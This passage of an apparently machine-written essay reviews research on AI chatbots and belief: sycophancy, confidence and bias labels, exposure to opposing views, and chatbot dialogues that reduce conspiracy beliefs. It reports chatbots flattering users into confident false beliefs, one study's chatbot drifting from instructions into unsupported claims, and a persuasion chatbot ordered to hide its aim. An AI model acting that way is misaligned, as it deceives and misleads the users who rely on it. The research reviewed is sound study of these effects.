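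Real chatbots also give reasons, and a user can still rely on them after losing trust in the chatbot. If the chatbot points out that the friend had ignored three messages, the user can confirm this from memory and use it as a justification. This is close to Kunda's illusion of objectivity, except that the chatbot, rather than the user, selected the fact.

Knowing about flattery may not protect even an ideal reasoner over a long conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how sycophantic it is. With each message, the user updates their beliefs about both the question and the chatbot. If the chatbot flatters too much, its answers follow the user's messages so closely that the user grows sceptical. But a chatbot that flatters less can still lead the user into a confident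 false belief. The study did not test people, who might be more suspicious than the simulated user or much less.

### Warnings against unwelcome answers

Source labels seem to have more effect when the chatbot disagrees with the user. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the view that most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

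Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, among those who saw the stronger message. The share who abandoned the misconception altogether was 34.4 percent with no message and 22.1 percent with the stronger one. The difference between the two groups is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.24, larger than any effect of the banners in the experiment on flattery.

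The conversations give some idea of why. DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected people might stop making an effort or dismiss the chatbot's arguments, but found little sign of either. People who saw the stronger message wrote and argued more. They also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). They used the message about the source as a reason to resist correction. This is a serious drawback for labels, because an accurate statement about a chatbot's bias could help people hold on to a false belief.

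A warning can have such an effect without mentioning political parties. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a general notice about one-sided AI roughly halved persuasion by a chatbot that mostly argued against the user's view, without significantly reducing trust in AI overall.

These experiments differed in their topics, chatbots and wording, and halving a small effect can be a small change in absolute terms, so they are weak evidence that people heed warnings only when they dislike what they hear. That explanation would fit Kunda's report that people were too harsh on research they disagreed with. A fair test would put the same banner above a chatbot that agrees with half of its users and disagrees with the rest. If the banner mainly weakened the effect of disagreement, it would make one-sided beliefs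 harder to correct.

The need for a warning also depends on how the chatbot behaves without special instructions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it, but talking to it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together on average. This effect was statistically significant in ten of the 30 kinds of decision, compared with the one or two expected by chance at the lenient threshold used. People moved significantly further apart in only one. Perhaps a few opposing arguments have a large effect on someone who hadn't thought of them. If so, a banner that led people to discount what an ordinary chatbot says could also lead them to dismiss some useful disagreement.

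### What "80% confident" should mean

Labels on claims avoid part of this problem because they show readers which statements to doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checkers' warning labels have shown promise in reducing belief in false content, and they cite Martel and Rand (2024), who found that such labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. A chatbot's confidence label leaves readers more to interpret, though, because it gives a degree of doubt rather than the verdict a fact-checker's label usually gives.

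A degree of doubt is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that claims with a given level of confidence turn out to be true about that often. Of 100 claims labelled "80% confident", about 80 should be true. Suppose a chatbot labels 200 claims and someone checks them all:

| Label | Claims | True | How far the label is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident | 100 | 75 | 15 points too high |
| 60% confident | 100 | 55 | 5 points too high |

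The average error, weighted by the number of claims in each row, is 10 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error.

Calibrated labels can still be uninformative. In the example, 130 of the 200 claims are true, so a chatbot that labeled every claim "65% confident" would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help readers tell true claims from false ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the labels make that distinction. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The overconfident labels score 0.230 and the uniform ones 0.228. Changing the overconfident labels to 75 and 55 percent, which keeps the distinction between them and corrects the numbers, lowers the score to 0.218.

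A chatbot can produce a confidence figure in several ways:

- The system can read it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. This works best for short answers such as yes or no, because a longer answer can be worded in many ways that share the probability between them.
- The model can state a number when asked, though the number is more text that it has generated and needs checking like any other.
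- The system can ask the same question 20 times and count how often the answers agree. If 16 agree, the figure is 80 percent, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.
- Developers can train a second, smaller program to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

Whichever method a company uses, it has to check its confidence figures against questions whose answers are known. A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may be poorly calibrated on health or politics, or on slanted questions. In the tests of language models that answer from retrieved documents, accuracy was lower when a question presupposed the wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time on neutral questions but 60 percent of the time on questions that assume something false. If it labels all its answers "80% confident", the label is accurate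 for people who ask neutrally but 20 points too high for people who start out wrong.

A better way to check whether a question's slant affected the answer would be to ask it in opposite ways and lower the confidence if the answers conflict. Asking the same slanted question 20 times wouldn't reveal the effect, because every repetition has the same slant. Google's answers about Sheffield would fail the better check, because they made the city sound dangerous or safe depending on how Stafford asked.

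Even perfectly calibrated confidence labels do not solve the main problem with narrow queries, because they describe only the reliability of the claims an answer includes. A chatbot could list ten faults of nuclear power and correctly label each one "95% confident". The list would still omit the arguments in favour, and the labels might make it look more thorough. The decision to build reactors also depends on values, which cannot be given a confidence percentage.

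### When "uncertain" becomes permission to believe

According to Kunda, motivated readers need only enough support to justify the conclusion they want, not proof, and a label such as "evidence is mixed" may supply it. Someone who hopes their diet is healthy can read the label as "it might work for me" or, if it appears beside a finding that the diet is harmful, as "nobody has proved that".

Readers can still interpret numerical confidence labels to suit their existing views, though less easily than verbal ones. Suppose a balanced answer about nuclear power lists five faults and five merits, each labeled "70% confident". If the labels are accurate, a reader should expect three or four of the claims on each side to be true. An opponent of nuclear power who accepts any fault that is more likely than not, but requires 90% confidence for a merit, will accept all five faults and none of the merits.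 This reader has read every label correctly and may feel rigorous, because each standard sounds reasonable.

Vague labels make matters worse because "mixed" can mean that two small studies disagree, that three of 50 good studies are outliers, or that people agree on the facts but dispute what matters. A label that gave the reason would be harder to interpret as support for a preferred answer. For example, "most large studies find no benefit, but two small ones do" shows the person with the diet which way the evidence leans. Such a label takes up more space than a coloured mark, and readers can still skip it.

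A chatbot could also address the double standard by pairing a confidence label with the kind of question that made people fairer in the experiments Kunda reviewed, such as "Would 70 percent be enough if this claim went against your view?" Users could ignore the question, and the chatbot wouldn't have to guess their view. The question would become tiresome beside every claim, so it would probably work best once, next to the claim that the conclusion depends on most.

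## Exposure to opposing sources, and how often it backfires

Unlike a confidence label, a chatbot can supply the opposing arguments that an answer leaves out. But those arguments might backfire, for example by leaving an opponent of nuclear power more opposed than before. Something similar seemed to happen to Republicans in a well-known experiment on Twitter (now X), so designers have some reason to worry.

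### A month of the other side's tweets

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, in October 2017, they offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. People knew it would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what they would be about. Republicans got a liberal bot and Democrats a conservative one, and both retweeted posts by politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups. About 57 percent of the Republicans and 65 percent of the Democrats accepted. To keep them reading, the researchers paid them up to $18 more to complete weekly surveys about the tweets, including a question about an animal picture the bot had posted and then deleted.

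Everyone rated ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, more conservative than those who didn't (p = .008). Democrats ended up 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be due to chance (p = .45). A rough calculation from the published figures puts the gap between the two shifts at about two standard errors, on the border of statistical significance, so the parties may not really have differed.

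The paper also gives a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the tweets correctly. The estimate would have grown even if closer reading didn't cause more backfire, because the method takes the difference between everyone who received the offer and everyone who didn't, and attributes all of it to the people who count as having complied. Only 17 percent of the Republicans with an offer passed every question, so the method divides the difference by about 0.17. It also assumes that the bot had no effect on the other 128 Republicans who followed it. The evidence for the larger figure is no stronger, with a t value of 2.53 compared with 2.68 for the original 0.12.

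Bail and colleagues couldn't determine why Republicans became more conservative. A month of extra political content of any kind, or more posts by women and ethnic minorities, might have had the same effect. The bots also retweeted prominent partisans, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. For someone who asks about nuclear power, the equivalent would be a month of posts by politicians they dislike, which is very different from a paragraph on carbon emissions.

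### Subscriptions, cable news and Facebook feeds

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a large experiment on Facebook that randomly offered people subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets. Users could decline the offer, or subscribe and scroll past the posts. The offers still changed the slant of the news sites that people visited. Exposure to opposing news made people less negative about the other party, but Levy found no evidence that an outlet's leaning affected their political opinions.

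An offer like this meets the standard for control, because people can see it, refuse it, and keep all their usual sources. However, Facebook's algorithm partly undid their choice, because it was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets even when they had subscribed to them. A chatbot's memory could similarly weaken a user's standing request to be challenged.

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested much heavier exposure on people who had more reason to resist it. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN. Their recruits reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 percent called themselves Republicans, according to CJR (2022). Of the 763 participants, 304 received $15 an hour to watch CNN in September 2020 and averaged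 5.8 hours a week, as Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports. Their pay depended on quizzes about the programmes, and they answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

In Picot's interview *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla say the CNN group came to see COVID-19 as more important than the harm done by racial protests, and became less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. The researchers had half expected these viewers to resist everything CNN told them. The group also rated Donald Trump 3 points lower than the other viewers did on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of warmth that normally runs from 0 to 100. The researchers found no effect on how the group voted in the presidential election.

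The viewers also became more sceptical that Fox would discuss something bad Trump had done, by 0.20 standard deviations. Showing people what a favourite source leaves out may be one of the more useful effects of opposing material, and it doesn't require anyone to change sides. But the CNN group also learned less of the information favourable to conservatives in stories that mainly Fox covered. They had exchanged some gaps in their knowledge for others, which is a good reason for a chatbot to add the other side to an answer rather than replace one side with the other.

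Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) instead tested showing people less from their own side, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 consenting users.

| Source of the posts people saw | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
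| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Politically opposed | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

None of the eight main attitude measures, including hostility to the other party, extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, so a backfire as large as the one among Republicans in Bail's study is unlikely here.

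People with the altered feed saw less extra political content from the other side than the table suggests, because most of what people see on Facebook isn't about politics. They saw about 16 more posts a day from opposed sources, but political posts made up only about 7 percent of the typical American user's feed. If that share applied here, only about one of the extra posts each day was political. The rest might have been personal posts, such as holiday photographs. An increase this small would be unlikely to change anyone's view of an issue like tax policy, so the result is much better evidence about Facebook feeds than about opposing arguments.

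### Newer experiments with feeds

Since 2024, researchers have altered feeds in several other ways, often without help from the platforms. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Stray, Baker and colleagues compared five new ranking methods on three platforms at once (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's algorithm or a chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

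| Experiment | People | Change and duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | Hostile posts moved down or up, for seven days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 in four experiments | Mainly slanted or balanced video recommendations, for 15 to 30 minutes | None detected |
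| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | One of five new rankings, for up to six months | Gap in warmth between own and other party narrower by 1.5 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | X's algorithm on or off, for seven weeks | Turning it on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right; turning it off had no detectable effect |

One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested comes closest to unsolicited counterevidence. It inserted news on subjects the user already followed, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. Only this ranking and one other significantly reduced hostility between parties on their own. The other promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and moved insults and outrage down. A third ranking showed people posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position, but its effect wasn't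 significant. With about 1,400 people per ranking, the differences between rankings are too uncertain to tell which worked best.

The benefits were also small. Across all five rankings, an index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the change itself, because the extension worked only on desktop computers. That is plausible, but the platform would also have to deal with users' complaints.

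The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues concerned the tone of posts more than the balance of views. The posts they moved expressed attitudes such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moving them down made room for other posts. Most participants (74 percent) noticed no effect on their experience of X. A product that did this without telling users would fail the standard for control, but the result suggests that chatbots should present the other side's evidence without its insults.

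Gauthier and colleagues found a different pattern from Bail's. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts shown to Democrats from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, but their views hardly changed. Most of the shift to the right was among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Some users also began following conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds after the algorithm was turned off. This may explain why turning it off changed so little, and it gives reason to doubt that a few balanced answers could undo years of one-sided reading.

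### What became of the backfire effect

Bail and colleagues tested a month of political messages, but the term "backfire effect" comes from narrower research on correcting factual mistakes. In *When Corrections Fail*, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) had people read mock news stories with or without a correction. In an experiment conducted in 2005, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded became more convinced that it did.

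The finding was uncertain from the start. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives as intended. According to *Processing political misinformation* (2017), they suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives in the meantime. They may be right, but they proposed this after the fact, and a chance result in 2005 would explain the reversal just as well.

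In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) then ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They corrected claims on 52 issues, choosing polarised subjects where backfire seemed most likely, and found that none of the corrections triggered it. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) gave people evidence against their opinions in three large survey experiments and found no sign that it strengthened those opinions.

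A related theory holds that a correction can backfire by making the myth more familiar, so fact-checkers were often told not to repeat false claims. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) found little evidence for the theory. The paper identifies only one clear demonstration, an unpublished experiment in which people read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine and, half an hour later, remembered many of the myths as facts. If a user asks a chatbot "why does nuclear power emit more carbon than coal?", the chatbot can therefore probably repeat the claim to correct it.

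Researchers now regard backfire as unusual and dependent on special conditions, if it occurs at all. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) still calls it a "hypothesized phenomenon", 16 years after the paper that made it famous. Fear of backfire is therefore a poor reason for designers to leave accurate counterevidence out of an answer. They have better reason to be careful about whose words the answer uses, given the result from Bail and colleagues.

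### When the fact changes and the loyalty doesn't

People may accept a correction without changing their broader opinions. *Processing political misinformation* describes experiments, run before the 2016 presidential election, in which people rated false statements Trump had made during his campaign and then read explanations of why they were false. His supporters believed the statements less afterwards, but they didn't change how they planned to vote.

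This isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose someone's view of nuclear power is the average of five judgments on a seven-point scale: safety, waste, cost, building time and the risk of weapons. If they learn that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal, their judgment of safety might rise by two points. Their overall view then rises by only 0.4 points, even though they have accepted the evidence completely. Voting for a candidate depends on many more than five things, so a single fact has an even smaller effect.

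The same arithmetic is compatible with motivated reasoning. The person could accept the death rate and then decide that safety was never their main objection. If safety now counts for a tenth of their overall view instead of a fifth, the correction has half the effect. This would fit Kunda's illusion of objectivity, and an observer can't easily tell it from an honest change of mind about what matters.

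Opinions about the source can be just as hard to change. The Fox viewers learned a good deal from CNN, but their opinion of CNN didn't improve, so people can evidently learn from a source they still distrust. In a week-long experiment with a news website, *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022) found that a feed with more news from the other side's outlets softened Democrats' belief that Fox News is unfair, but not Republicans' belief that MSNBC is.

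### What an average can hide

An average shift towards the evidence doesn't prove that nobody moved the other way. Suppose that balanced answers move 90 percent of users towards the evidence by 0.2 standard deviations and push the other 10 percent away from it by 0.6. The average is

0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12

which a researcher would report as a small success. One user in ten would have reacted three times as strongly in the wrong direction.

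Such a minority would be hard to find. Even an 80 percent chance of detecting the average shift of 0.12 requires about 1,100 people in each group. The resisters would widen the spread of opinions among people who saw the balanced answers, so one way to look for them without knowing who they are is to measure that spread. But if they started with the same mix of opinions as everyone else, the standard deviation would rise by less than 3 percent, and detecting that would take about 10,000 people in each group.

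Researchers more often divide participants by measured traits. Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 subgroup effects on their main outcomes, with subgroups defined by characteristics such as ideology, political knowledge and digital literacy. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so it is unlikely that strong conservatives, for example, reacted badly as a group. The tests were less likely to detect resistance among people who shared no measured trait, such as those who had just argued with a relative about politics.

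Some people who would resist opposing sources never enter the experiments that test exposure to them. Broockman and Kalla assigned Fox viewers to CNN only if they had already said they would watch it for money. This doesn't bias the comparison between the paid and unpaid groups, but the results describe only Fox viewers who were willing to try CNN.

### People who hadn't asked

These participants were scrolling through a feed or watching television, often for pay, and had not typed a question. The opposing material they saw was about whatever was in the news. A person who asks why nuclear energy is bad is already thinking about it and will probably read at least the start of the answer. One paragraph of counterevidence may therefore affect that belief more than three months of a slightly different Facebook feed. Leung and Urminsky's experiments support this, since a single broad answer changed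 opinions more than most of the feed experiments did, though on less political subjects.

Asking a question could also make people harder to persuade. Liu and colleagues point out that experiments which force everyone to watch a video can mislead, because the video may have different effects on people who would have chosen it and people who wouldn't. They let their own participants pick each video from four recommendations, and found that more balanced recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their opinions. Someone with a motivated query has made a much more definite choice than someone who clicks on a video, and may be looking for reasons to dismiss whatever doesn't fit their view.

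Payment also hides annoyance, because it gave Bail's participants a reason to keep following a bot they disliked. These experiments are therefore fairly reassuring about belief but much less so about reactance, and they can't reproduce the public anger a company may face when it adds opposing views to a product.

Conversations in which an AI rebuts a user's stated belief are more like queries, although the user has usually agreed to the discussion. In a direct test, people would type their own questions, report privately what they hoped to find, and then be randomly given a narrow or a broad answer. If people who want confirmation are as rare as they were in Leung and Urminsky's chatbot experiment, researchers would have to recruit about 11,000 people to get the roughly 800 they need for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in that group. Recruiting people with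 an obvious stake in the answer, such as residents fighting a new power plant, would be cheaper.

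## AI conversations that rebut a belief the user holds

Unlike television programmes and social media feeds, a chatbot can respond to a person's reasons for believing something. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on people who believed conspiracy theories, a group with a reputation for ignoring evidence.

Each participant described a theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. A language model restated the belief in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants understood the AI to be neutral, but it argued against the theory and responded to the reasons they had given. Afterwards they rated the sentence again. A control group talked to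 the AI about something unrelated.

Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory they discussed fell by about 20 percent, and the drop was still there two months later. The effect sizes in the two experiments (Cohen's d of 0.79 and 1.15) were two to three times the 0.39 that Leung and Urminsky found for broad chatbot answers, though the tasks were very different. Participants also believed less in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered.

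In 2026, the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper's data. Journals use these notices to alert readers to a possible problem while they look into it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The main finding still looks solid. The corrected data, released that September, cover 2,044 believers and still show a drop of about 20 percent that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, whose 2010 paper with Jason Reifler began the debate about backfire, also said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

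### Removing one ingredient at a time

These conversations were long, polite, personal and full of facts, and people thought the machine they were talking to was neutral. Any of these features might explain the effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand report two experiments with 2,193 people that removed the features one by one. The first, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, compared several versions of the conversation but had no control group. Participants initially rated their belief at about 82 out of 100 on average.

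| What the chatbot did | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Argued with evidence, as in the 2024 experiments | 10.9 |
| Gave facts and counterarguments, with instructions to inform and not persuade | 11.6 |
| Kept its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Argued in what participants thought of as a debate | 11.9 |
| Argued after participants had learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
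| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the first. Even its 3.8-point drop may overstate its effect, because only people who rated their belief at 50 or above could take part, and people selected for high scores tend to score slightly lower when asked again, even without any intervention.

The sentence that people rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating could have meant they had given up one bad argument while still believing the theory. In another version of the study, the researchers left that evidence out of the sentence, and belief still fell by 13.3 points. People therefore don't seem to have been conceding only details.

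The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, unlike the first, had a control group, who discussed cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group, 14.6 points among people who had the full conversation and 11.8 points among those who received a single message answering their reasons. Relative to the control group, the single message had an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. The back and forth may therefore add something, but not much. Of those assigned to the conversation, 5.1 percent dropped out before the final rating, compared with 0.8 percent of those assigned to the single message. Counting everyone who dropped out as unchanged made little difference to the results.

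These effects are large for a few minutes of reading, but the typical participant who had the full conversation still thought the theory more likely true than false. Average belief in this group fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Of those who started above 50, 23 percent ended below it, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group.

### Why the facts mattered

Without evidence to use, the chatbot told people that their theory was false and then relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask a person who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

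One of those claims was that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. Someone who thinks the landing was staged because the flag seems to wave loses that reason when they learn about the rod. They can still believe in the hoax, but they need a different reason.

Warmth contributed much less to the drop in belief. The short version and the information-only version left out most of the friendly remarks, and neither was detectably less effective. Across four versions of the conversation, messages that relied more on facts or credible sources were associated with larger drops in belief, while rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were not. This evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison, because what the chatbot wrote depended partly on what the person had told it.

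Costello and colleagues consider their results hard to reconcile with a strong theory of motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes make them unresponsive to evidence. In Kunda's milder version, people need to find support for what they want to believe, so removing that support should weaken the belief, and it did. The second experiment also provides weak evidence of directional goals. The conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points relative to the control group among people who considered the conspiracy theory very important to their worldview, and by 14.7 points among the rest. The difference could be due to chance (p = .112), but it is in the direction Kunda's account predicts.

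Trust in AI explains only a little of the effect. In the combined data from this experiment and the two from 2024, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2 more points of belief change, but people with fairly low trust still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked on participants who thought they were talking to a human.

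### A short, open, factual reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot "why does nuclear power emit more carbon than coal?" and adds that they have read about the concrete and mining involved. These experiments suggest that the chatbot should send one short reply that plainly says the claim is wrong and addresses the concrete and mining with figures. It doesn't need to build rapport first or keep the user talking.

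The evidence is strongest for including facts and quite good for keeping the reply short. The short version reduced belief at least as much as the original with about half as many words and a third fewer factual claims, which also gives the user less to check.

The case for openness is weaker than it looks in the table. The first experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect. If telling people about the chatbot's aim had reduced the effect by 3 or 4 points, the researchers would probably have missed it. Their best estimate is a reduction of 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 2.5. So openness probably leaves most of the effect intact but may weaken it somewhat.

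A bigger difficulty for chatbot designers is that most users don't explain their beliefs. Participants in these experiments spent several minutes writing down what they believed and why. When a user only asks "why is nuclear energy bad", the chatbot can only respond to the most common objections. It could ask what worries the user most, but that adds a friction prompt to a question that may have been idle.

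The effect of a conversation also depends on its subject. On British political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a fixed message did, a larger advantage than in the conspiracy experiment. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later, whereas the drop in conspiracy beliefs hardly faded in two months. Perhaps this is because people keep hearing new arguments about issues such as taxes, whereas a fact that explains away a suspicion continues to do so.

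### When little is known

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025. There had been far less time to collect evidence about these attacks than about older subjects of conspiracy theories, such as the Moon landings. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 people who suspected a conspiracy.

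In both experiments, conversations that rebutted the participant's own theory lowered belief in it by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. They also lowered belief more than a fixed list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the experiment after the attack on Trump and 6.5 in the one after the attack on Kirk. The list therefore lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the unrelated chat.

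That result is discouraging for a balanced default, because an overview written for everyone is more like the list than a reply to one person's reasons. Together with the success of the single message in *Just the Facts*, it suggests that answering the person's reasons matters more than talking at length. But neither study directly compared a list, a tailored message and a conversation. Leung and Urminsky's broad answers also changed opinions without being tailored to anyone's reasons, though on subjects people were less invested in.

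Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the chatbot relied less on facts than it did with older theories. It spent more of its replies explaining how much remained unknown and asking people what evidence would support their suspicions. This is a sensible approach in the first week after an attack. But when investigators don't yet know what happened, it is harder to tell whether people who become less suspicious have also become more accurate, and a chatbot that talked everyone out of every early suspicion would sometimes be wrong.

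Whether the effect carries over to later events is unclear. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But after an attack on a church in Michigan, a follow-up with 872 participants from the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about that attack (p = .75). It did find a 3.3-point reduction in general belief in conspiracies, which was barely significant (p = .044).

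### Corrected, but no better at judging

Correcting one of a person's false beliefs does not necessarily make them better at spotting the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them if they were wrong, and then judged new items without help.

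In one study, a chatbot raised participants' accuracy by 21 percent on the items they discussed with it. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session had fallen 15.3 percent since the start of the study. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's own ability to detect misinformation.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Everyone used the chatbot, so no comparison group showed how much accuracy would have dropped through boredom alone, and each person judged only four new items at the end of a session. More importantly, accuracy at the beginning of each session, before the chatbot joined in, didn't change significantly. If people had been losing the skill, that accuracy should have dropped too. They may instead have tried less hard after a long discussion.

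The study shows fairly well that the conversations didn't teach people to recognise fake news. After a month of them, people were not detectably better at it, so these conversations work as corrections rather than boosts. A user who wants to be less easily fooled would need some other kind of practice, because a chatbot that supplies the answer each time gives them little reason to look for the answer themselves.

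### Participants who had not gone looking for support

Someone with a motivated query can close the window when the answer disappoints them. The participants in *Just the Facts* signed up for a paid survey of about 17 minutes without knowing that it concerned conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out. But they had a financial reason to read the chatbot's replies, and they hadn't asked it to support their belief, so it wasn't refusing a request.

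The method also doesn't work on every sample. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially lowered such beliefs in an experiment with 1,224 Americans who held them, and that participants who had disliked Jews came to view them more favourably. That is impressive, given how closely these beliefs are tied to prejudice. But *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, a study from the University of Maryland, found that participants mostly kept their original views. It also reports that its chatbot drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so the poor quality of the conversations, rather than the stubbornness of the belief, may explain the result.

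A chatbot's political reputation can also weaken its corrections. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, a message tying Sam Altman to the opposing party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent, and a plainer partisan message about its training data reduced it by 23 percent. People who read instead that AI models have biases which companies try to correct, with no side named, were significantly easier to persuade than those who saw either partisan message. The resistance seems to come from believing that the chatbot favors the other side rather than from knowing that it is imperfect.

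The chatbot argued under the same instructions in every group, and supporters of both parties reacted similarly. But participants encountered the accusation only once, whereas in ordinary politics people hear such accusations repeatedly for years.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Openness had little detectable downside in *Just the Facts*, but a later experiment on policy issues found a large one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone used the same chatbot, but one group saw no notice and another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. Chatbot companies might use similar notices to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required them to make sure users know they are dealing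 with an AI. The third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed because at least 98 percent of people in every group, including the one without it, knew they had been talking to an AI. People learned something new from the instructions, and the chatbot's influence fell by half.

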